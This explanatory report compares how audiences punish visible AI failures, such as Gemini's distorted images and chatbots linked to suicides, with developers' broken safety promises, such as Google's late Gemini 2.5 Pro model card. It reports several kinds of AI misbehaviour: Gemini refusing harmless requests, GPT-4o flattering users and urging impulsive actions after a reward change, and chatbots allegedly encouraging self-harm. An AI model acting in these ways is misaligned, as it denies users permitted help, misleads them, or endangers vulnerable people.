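# Which AI safety failures audiences punish: visible product harms and broken safety promises

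## Safety promises, audiences and how a penalty is measured

In February 2024, Google switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after users shared historically false ones it had made. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments for major releases. Nolan and Kahn still could not find the report on 9 April (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

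The false pictures were a visible product harm, which is a failure that outsiders can see in a product's output or in what happened to a person or system. The missing report was a commitment breach, in which a developer breaks or weakens a published safety promise, whether or not harm has followed. Audiences tend to react quickly and loudly to visible harms, and much more quietly to broken promises. Explaining this difference requires knowing what developers promised and who could hold them to it, and measuring punishment by more than the number of angry headlines.

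### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

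Nine of those twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. In biology, a model reaches this threshold once it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation.

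The developer tests a model, trying to draw out everything it can do, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the developer adds protection, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Most of the frameworks also include a promise to stop if the protection falls short. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra, and paused the work on it that did not meet stricter security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Safety rules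 of this kind can therefore delay a developer's work, although the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result.

Outsiders mostly learn of that judgement from the system card, which some developers call a model card. It is the report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes alongside the model. If the card comes late, people use the model for weeks while nobody outside the developer can check whether it followed its own framework. At first, that is the only harm, so it makes a poor news story.

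### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, which matters most here, the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report would cover safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

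The promise had no deadline and covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own best model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A developer with a late report could therefore answer that it had never named a date, or that the model fell outside the promise.

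Wang and colleagues also tried to assess whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score does not prove a breach, because a company may have done the work without disclosing it. The difficulty of scoring may be more telling. Two of the researchers marked every indicator separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 marks, about a quarter, in large part because the wording was so vague. If specialists with a rubric disagree this often, newspaper readers have little chance of judging whether a company kept its promises.

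The Seoul commitments were more specific. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if it reached them. "In the extreme", signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to be transparent with the public about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

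The number of signatories later grew to 20. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of them had still not published a framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

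The Seoul text complicates any charge of promise-breaking because it let signatories change their approach as the science developed, provided they told the public and gave reasons. Revision has been routine since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions by July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework that August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A developer that weakens a safeguard and publicly explains why may have complied with the Seoul text, but someone who relied on the old safeguard could still reasonably feel cheated.

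### Who enforces a voluntary promise

Neither set of commitments carried a penalty. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that the 2023 pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of the frameworks into law, but because these began as voluntary promises, their main enforcers were audiences, meaning any groups able to reward or punish a developer.

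Users can cancel a subscription or move to a rival, often within minutes. Business customers have more money at stake but are slower to leave, because they have contracts and have built software around a model. They can refuse to renew or demand guarantees. Investors can sell shares, or withhold new money from a private company. Staff can resign, leak documents or sign open letters, and they are the most likely to know about a breach first. Most other audiences depend on the press to find out that something has happened, though the press can't fine a company itself.

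The remaining audiences are part of the state. Legislators can summon executives and pass laws. Regulators can investigate, restrict a product and impose fines, but only where a statute gives them the power (ordinary consumer law may cover a misleading public promise). Courts can award damages or order a company to change its conduct, but only after someone with a recognised injury sues, whereas a user can act on a screenshot. Publishing a system card late seldom gives rise to such a lawsuit.

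A published promise is meant to make later misconduct more damaging to the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, make this argument about Anthropic's former promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. They argue that releasing a model in breach of that promise would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. They expect no such reaction if Anthropic publishes a report conceding that risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. This prediction assumes that audiences notice broken promises.

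### Putting a number on punishment

A reputational penalty is the loss a developer suffers because others think worse of it, apart from fines, damages and repair costs. For a company with listed shares, the usual tool is the event study, a method that estimates what a piece of news did to the share price by removing the market's own movement:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return comes from the share's past behaviour. The analyst takes some months of trading before the news and fits a line,

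expected return = α + β × market return

where β measures how strongly the share moves with the market and α is its average drift. Suppose that β is 1.2, α is zero, and the share falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%. The expected return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%. If the company was worth $500 billion, investors have marked it down by $14 billion because of the news. Suppose they expect $4 billion of that to go on fines, damages and repairs. The other $10 billion is the estimated reputational penalty. (All these figures are invented.)

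The calculation is simple, but its result is harder to trust for a single event, because share prices move every day for unknown reasons. If this share's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 1.5%, a drop of 2.8% is about 1.9 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other news on the same day is a bigger problem. If the company also reports weak earnings, no formula can separate the two effects. Researchers get round this by averaging over many similar events, which works for oil spills and plane crashes, but there have not yet been many AI scandals at listed companies.

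Many of the companies that matter had no share price. OpenAI was unlisted when it revised its framework in April 2025, as was Anthropic when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic was about to list its shares that November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, so event studies of its later conduct may become possible. The substitutes for earlier events are rough. Funding-round valuations come months apart and reflect much else, and user and revenue figures are available only where the company releases them. Even for large listed companies, the share price may not show the penalty. A chatbot is a small part of Google's business, so a serious loss of trust in it might barely move the shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

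Even a clean abnormal return reflects only the opinion of investors, who care about profit. A company's share price could rise on news that it breached a commitment if investors think a looser threshold will let it release products sooner. A window of a few days also can't show a lasting penalty, meaning a loss of users, revenue, value or freedom to act that can still be measured a year after the event. Extending the window to a year lets in so much unrelated news that the result means very little for a single company. Evidence of a lasting penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as contracts that customers never renewed or a court order still in force.

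### Salience and seriousness

Salience is how readily an event draws and holds attention. Seriousness is the harm done plus the harm risked, where the harm risked is its probability times its size. The two can come far apart. Imagine a product that is certain to injure 1,000 people, and a decision that creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring 10 million. The expected toll is the same:

1 × 1,000 = 1,000

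1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000

The faulty product harms a thousand people who can be named and photographed, and who may hire lawyers. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, nothing happens after the risky decision. Reporters then have no victim to interview, and the person who made the decision can truthfully say that everyone is fine.

Audiences who ignore commitment breaches aren't necessarily making a mistake. The example works because it supplies the probability, which nobody knows in real cases. It also matters how much a breach changes the risk. A company that drops an ineffective safeguard adds no risk, however bad the broken promise looks. Lateness may be even less serious. If the model was safe all along, a report that arrives three weeks late only keeps the public from checking its safety for those three weeks. A quiet reaction is a distortion only if the breach mattered more than the reaction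 suggests, and people dispute whether most breaches did.

### Questions for each case, and the rival explanations

Comparing a hateful chatbot with a withdrawn pledge means asking the same things of both.

- Who was harmed, if anyone, and can outsiders name them?
- How soon did audiences react?
- Which audiences were they? A week of anger on social media and a letter from a regulator are very different punishments.
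- What did it cost the developer in money, users, staff or freedom to act?
- What did the developer change, and did it change the product, the policy or only the wording?
- What remained a year later? For most events of 2026 nobody can answer this yet.

Six explanations compete to account for the answers, and each leads to a different expectation.

| If penalties depend on... | ...then one would expect |
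|---|---|
| Salience | Heavy penalties for failures that fit in a screenshot, even when the harm is small |
| Seriousness | Penalties that grow with harm done and risked, so that a weakened safeguard against biological weapons costs more than an embarrassing picture |
| Harm to a paying customer | Lost business when the injured party is a buyer, and little when it is a bystander |
| A victim with a legal claim | Costs that arrive late, through the courts, and outlast the news coverage |
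| A clear culprit | Lighter penalties where a user, a supplier or several developers share the blame |
| Doubt about whether the promise was broken at all | Heavier penalties for breaking exact, dated promises than for breaking vague ones |

These explanations overlap heavily. A death that a family blames on a chatbot is both salient and serious, and it has a victim, a legal claim, a named company and often a paying customer, so one such case is not enough to distinguish the explanations. Cases with only some of these features are more informative, such as a serious intrusion into a computer system whose owner was never the developer's customer, or a breach of a promise to do something by a set date.

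Doubt is probably the explanation people outside the field think of least. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises people had relied on. Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They thought Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding, but pointed out that it had always been conditional, because a footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

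## Google's faulty image generator and its late safety report

Google committed both kinds of failure about thirteen months apart. Comparing them is fairer than comparing two different developers, because Google had the same owner and the same main business, search advertising, both times. Anyone who looked at the images could see the 2024 failure, but people could notice the 2025 failure only if they knew that Google had promised to publish a safety report.

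### What the image tool drew, and why

At the beginning of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature that made pictures, including pictures of people, from written requests. Within three weeks, X users were sharing its pictures of a Black Viking, an Asian Nazi soldier and a female Pope, as DIGIT recalled later that year. Fox journalists asked Gemini several times for a picture of a white person, and it refused each time on the ground that this "reinforces harmful stereotypes", according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. One X user found that it would draw a Black family but not white people.

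Google paused pictures of people on Thursday 22 February. The next day Raghavan (2024), one of its senior vice presidents, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for someone walking a dog may not want to see one ethnicity every time. The tuning made no exception for requests that settle who the people are, such as a scene from history, and this produced the strange pictures. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

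Both faults came from attempts to avoid giving offence. Raghavan apologised and promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he did not explain why Google's testers had missed the faults. The following Tuesday, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable".

The repair took much longer than Google expected. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that pictures of people would return within a few weeks. They returned at the end of August, six months after the pause, and at first only for paying customers writing in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google reported better test sets and more adversarial testing. It also ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors.

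Because of the failure, Google went half a year without a feature that its rivals could offer, and it changed the product. Nobody was injured. The people who felt insulted belonged to a very large group, and few of them had paid for the tool or had an obvious legal claim. If penalties depended on how serious the harm was, or on whether a victim could sue, Google's penalty should have been small.

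### What Alphabet's shares lost

On Monday 26 February, Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% to $138.75, their lowest close since 5 January and their second-steepest daily loss in a year, according to Greek Reporter (2024). Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, using Dow Jones data, reported that the shares had fallen 5.4% since the pause, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had lost 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite, which holds more technology shares, had lost 0.6%.

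These figures are enough for a rough event study. The simplest version sets α at zero and β at one, which assumes that Alphabet would otherwise have moved exactly with the index:

against the S&P 500: −5.4% − (−0.3%) = −5.1%

against the Nasdaq: −5.4% − (−0.6%) = −4.8%

Alphabet was worth $1.798 trillion at the time of the pause, so the abnormal loss was $86 billion to $92 billion. The choice of β hardly matters because the market barely moved. With a β of 1.5 against the S&P 500, the expected return would be −0.45% and the abnormal return −4.95%.

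Chance is harder to rule out over the whole period than on the Monday alone. If unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the invented figure from the previous section, then a one-day fall of 4.5% is three standard deviations, which is rare. The standard deviation of random movements grows with the square root of the number of days, so over the whole period of about four trading days it is 1.5% × √4 = 3%. The abnormal return of −5.1% is then only 1.7 standard deviations, so the evidence that investors reacted to anything comes mostly from the fall on Monday, 26 February.

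That date is odd. A copy of the Fox Business story shows the shares at $137.43, and a 5.4% fall to that price implies a starting price of about $145.30. Monday's 4.5% fall to $138.75 implies about the same closing price on Friday. So the price had scarcely changed between the pause and Friday's close, although the pictures were all over social media and Google had publicly withdrawn the feature.

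Investors may have needed a weekend of news coverage to take the matter in, or they may have been reacting to analysts' commentary. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*, written during Monday's trading, quotes a research note by Ben Reitzes of Melius Research, who warned that the mistakes could make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI". An event study cannot separate the pictures' effect on the share price from the effect of the commentary.

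The press reported several different losses, largely because journalists measured them at different times. The Monday figure in Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Faces ‘Clear and Present Danger’ of Falling Short in AI* (2024) is the easiest to check.

| Reported loss | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $70 billion | Part of 26 February, while the market was open | Bloomberg |
| $80 billion | The whole of 26 February | Bloomberg Law |
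| About $90 billion | "This week", as of 27 February | Greek Reporter |
| $96.9 billion | From the pause to about 28 February | Fox Business |

Alphabet was worth $1.8 trillion, so a 4.5% fall is a loss of $81 billion, and the $80 billion figure is about right for the Monday. The $90 billion figure is difficult to reproduce. The Edge Singapore later gave it as the loss on a single day, but a 4.5% fall would equal $90 billion only if Alphabet had been worth $2 trillion. None of the four figures is adjusted for the movement of the wider market.

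There is little sign of lasting damage to Alphabet's value. In early March investors still valued the company at about 19 times its expected profits, the lowest multiple among the biggest American technology companies, although that discount reflected much wider doubts about its future. The live ticker on the Fox page has since shown Alphabet at $323.10, more than twice the price after the sell-off. A rise over so long a period does not prove that investors forgave the company, but it gives little support to the claim that the pictures did permanent harm.

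### What investors were afraid of

Analysts writing at the time of the $80 billion loss mostly focused on Google's competitive position rather than the offense it had caused. Reitzes had been arguing that AI was about to change how people search the web, which gave Google's competitors a rare opportunity. He thought the opportunity would grow if many users came to worry about Google's errors and bias.

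The full Bloomberg analysis, which TechCentral republished, makes the same case. Google expected nearly $200 billion of revenue from search that year, and Alphabet earned most of its profit from search. That income was at risk if another company built a better AI search engine. Tom Graff, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Facet, called falling behind in AI "a clear and present danger" to Alphabet. On this view, the images of the Viking and the Pope mattered to shareholders as evidence that Google could not build a working product.

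Two comparisons in the Bloomberg piece support this reading. Microsoft's shares came through its own chatbot controversies. The journalists attribute this to Microsoft having little to lose in search, since Bing had about 3.4% of the world market against Google's 91%. If investors were punishing bad chatbot behaviour as such, Microsoft's shares should have suffered too. In December 2023, Google's first Gemini model was well received and Alphabet's shares rose. Shares that rise after a successful demonstration and fall after an embarrassing one are following the company's prospects in AI, not necessarily its safety.

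An episode from February 2023 fits the same pattern even better because it involved no offence. Google published a promotional video in which Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Bove (2023) explained in *A robot's $100 billion error* that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004, long before the Webb telescope's launch. Reuters spotted the mistake, and Alphabet's shares were down nearly 8% by midday.

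That fall includes the market's own movement, so it is not exactly comparable with the −5.1% of 2024. Even so, the immediate fall was larger after a wrong answer about astronomy, in a product the public could not yet use, than after racially distorted pictures in a product already open to the public. Harm cannot explain this difference, but doubt about whether Google could match ChatGPT easily can, and that doubt was at its height in early 2023.

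Google could also worry investors by moving too fast on AI. In June 2023 Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein downgraded Alphabet because its rush to put AI answers into search might depress advertising prices. He wrote that the company had gone "from too slow to too fast" (Fortune, 2023). These reactions all relate to Google's income from search.

Reputation still played a part, because Reitzes's argument depended on users losing trust, but that trust was customers' confidence that the product works. The abnormal return of 2024 is therefore poor evidence that markets punish unsafe AI, and better evidence that they punish visible mistakes when those mistakes suggest that customers may leave.

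### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing system card

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much better answer to the worry that the company was falling behind. Google claimed that the model beat its rivals on common tests by "meaningful margins", but published no system card with the release.

Specialists objected first. Within days Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". The newsletter also said that hardly anyone was paying attention to the model. OpenAI had just given ChatGPT a new image generator, and people were busy turning their photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli.

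Journalists then spent two weeks asking Google where the report was. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told the news site TechCrunch that the report was delayed because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish a model card when the model went into full production. TIME later contrasted her explanation with Google's decision, days before she spoke, to open the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had said it wanted to get the model into more people's hands as soon as possible.

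Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Much of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the model's training and its scores on tests of ability. The safety results come from automated checks of ordinary content rules, where violations were 3.6% lower than for an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on text and 4.2% lower on requests that included an image. Google said it had done the evaluations for dangerous abilities that its safety framework requires, but gave no results from them.

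In the same document, Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many requests and sounded "preachy" when refusing. Excessive caution had also been one of the image tool's two problems a year earlier. Google openly reported this kind of fault, which had already embarrassed it in public, but still said little about the kind its safety framework is meant to catch.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager" and offered two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached every user. The first would be much worse, and outsiders could not tell which was true.

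Google published some of the missing safety information on 28 April in a 17-page update. The company reported that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but concluded that it had not reached a dangerous level. The update mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

Outsiders had waited 34 days for the April results, while OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that their own models might soon help people make biological weapons. Transformer's writer reasonably inferred that a stronger model might carry the same risk. The April update suggests the danger was smaller than feared, but Google could have addressed the concern on the first day if it had already finished the tests.

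### Whether Google broke its word

Google has denied breaking any promise. In April a spokesperson called the suggestion "inaccurate", and in August the company said it was fulfilling all its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. Its denial is more accurate for some promises, and some parts of them, than for others.

Google's own boasts about Gemini 2.5 Pro put it within the scope of the White House promise to publish safety reports. That promise had no deadline, so a report three weeks late does not strictly break it. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defense, because the promise applied to public releases, and a model that hundreds of millions of people can use for free is public in the ordinary sense. Google also treated the experimental version as representative when it suited the company, because the performance scores in the April card come from tests of the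 version it released on 25 March.

Google's position on content is even weaker. Its card of 16 April gave no results from adversarial testing or dangerous-capability evaluations, although its promise covered both. The wording let Google withhold dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose, but that defence is hard to believe because it published evaluation results twelve days later.

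The Seoul commitments of 2024 raise the separate question of who else had examined the model. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it tested the model itself before releasing it, and the wording lets Google decide whether outside evaluations are appropriate. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, alleges only that Google violated the spirit of this commitment.

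The campaigners' better argument rests on another clause, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. A company can comply by saying that no outsider took part, but hardly by declining to answer. In April Google did not respond when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. In August it told TIME that it had given the model to outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and that the institute had received it only after the public release.

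Google has a good defence against the charge of lateness, which its critics pressed hardest, but a poor one for the thin first model card and for saying nothing about outside testers for five months. To reach that judgement, a reader has to compare two sets of commitments with three versions of the safety report, whereas one picture of a Nazi soldier was enough to judge the image tool.

### Who reacted to the missing report

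An event study of the missing card would be almost useless because news about American tariffs moved the whole market on the day of the first major report. Nolan and Kahn published that report at 8:19 a.m. New York time on 9 April 2025, before the stock market opened, which would otherwise have suited an event study well.

A large market movement adds noise and magnifies any error in the analyst's estimate of β. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the market moves by 8% in a day, the estimate of β is wrong by 0.1, and the company is worth $2 trillion. The expected return is then wrong by 0.8 percentage points, or $16 billion. An error of that size could easily hide a modest reaction to a missing safety report, or lead the analyst to find a reaction that never happened.

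The story was also not new by then. Transformer had made the accusation in March and TechCrunch had published Google's excuse on 3 April, so any investor who followed the subject already knew. Using the release date as the event date would be even less informative, because on 25 March investors learned both that Google had a model many people considered the best in the world and that it had come without a system card. Shareholders had spent two years worrying that Google was falling behind, so the quality of the model was good news and surely mattered more to them than the missing card. The shares could have risen that day whatever investors thought of the broken promise.

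The model worked very well, which left users with an awkward choice. One reader commented under the Transformer article that they had been using it a lot that week and would now have to work out whether they could ethically continue. Users of the image generator in February 2024 did not have to weigh ethics against a product that worked, because it was giving them pictures they had not asked for.

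The organised reaction came slowly, from campaigners. On 30 June PauseAI held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office, for which it had expected more than 100 people. Protesters staged a mock trial of the company with a gavel and a jury, according to Mr Branding's blog post *Activists Question Google’s Commitment to AI Oversight Following Gemini 2.5 Pro Release* (2025). The trial gave photographers a way to illustrate a complaint about a missing document.

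On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter to Hassabis signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". The letter made three requests, each of which would close a gap that Google had used in its defence. It asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the governments and outside groups that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

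Sixty lawmakers are a serious audience, but they only wrote a letter, which Google could answer with a statement. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 his government was reportedly delaying its AI legislation to stay closer to the Trump administration.

PauseAI chose to protest against Google although other companies had similar records. OpenAI had also been late with a safety report that year, and xAI had published none for its latest model. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI in Britain, told TIME that the group concentrated on Google because DeepMind's headquarters were nearby, in London.

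### Google's later model cards

Google's record on timing seems to have improved. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list, gives the date Google published or last updated each card. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to 2.5 Pro, launched on 18 November 2025, and Gemini 3.8 Flash launched on 2 September 2026. Each model's card is dated the day of its launch, so both cards must have been public by then.

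It is less clear whether Google published the model card for Gemini 4 Argon late. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026, with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The list dates the card 13 October, thirteen days later, but that may be the date of an update to an earlier version.

The criticism of 2025 may have contributed to the improvement, but the new laws in California and the European Union give Google a more pressing reason to publish on time. The list still partly reflects the old argument, since it has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released only as an experimental model.

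## Chatbots linked to suicides and delusions

Chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or deepened a user's delusions have left many injured people with an obvious reason to sue, which neither of Google's failures did. No other harm from an AI product has drawn such a sustained reaction. The first lawsuit over a death dates from October 2024, and American states were still filing new suits in November 2026. Most of the suits concern OpenAI's ChatGPT, which more than doubled its weekly users over much of the same period.

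### Why a chatbot agrees too readily

Many of the lawsuits blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. Ordinary training can produce it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the developer has the model answer a prompt, scores the answer, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the developer decides how much each signal counts.

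Suppose there are only two signals, quality and user approval, and that w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a chatbot's training reward gives weight w to user approval and the remaining weight to answer quality, and a user asks about a business plan that will probably fail. To use invented numbers, an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality but 0.5 for approval, because people dislike bad news. A flattering answer scores 0.4 for quality and 0.95 for approval. If w is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.78 overall and the flattering one about 0.57. If w is 0.6, the honest answer scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.73, so training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody wants that. The switch comes when w is about 0.53.

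On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version.

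OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of trial users liked it, and the company launched it. One measure in such trials is the same thumbs-up feedback that had just been added to the model's training, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future releases.

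ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and any of them could see the flattery. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The best-known death, that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, happened two weeks before the update, so the update did not cause it. The rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o that still had the features the plaintiffs blame in their lawsuits, including a human-like manner and a memory that stores personal details.

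### The Garcia case against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented personas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) recounts that Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that one of its chatbots had pushed him to kill himself. She also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's two founders in 2024.

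The defendants argued that a chatbot is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply, and that the chatbot's messages were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let the claims over design and missing warnings proceed. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reads the ruling as a rejection of the service argument, because Garcia was complaining about features such as the lack of age checks rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads it more narrowly and says the court left open whether the chatbot was a product. The narrow reading is a safer guide to later cases, because a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

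No court decided whether the allegations were true. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

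Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted the settlement with the position of social media companies, which were then weeks from trial over similar claims. In March, courts in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Character.AI and Google had paid an unknown sum to avoid that risk and weeks of public evidence at trial.

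### Raine and the suits that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides*, their complaint alleges that ChatGPT suggested ways to hide his behaviour from them and offered to help him write a suicide note.

OpenAI denies causing Raine's death and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, whose terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company also claims that Raine told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11, years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot the way the company had programmed it to act.

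OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times in nine months, according to *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*, from the Russian site Ferra.ru. A jury could take that as proof that the safeguard worked and he evaded it, or it could conclude that OpenAI designed the software to continue the conversation even after detecting a crisis a hundred times.

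Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four over deaths and three by people who say ChatGPT harmed their mental health. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve cases, including Raine's, so that one judge could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until that judge was in place, which delayed one that had been heading for a jury. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, an overview from November 2026, lists Raine among the suits OpenAI still faces and mentions no verdict.

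Some later plaintiffs represent people other than the chatbot's user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate, arguing that the suit for his mother covered the same events. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that the judge refused on 13 April 2026 because the causes of the two deaths may be separate questions.

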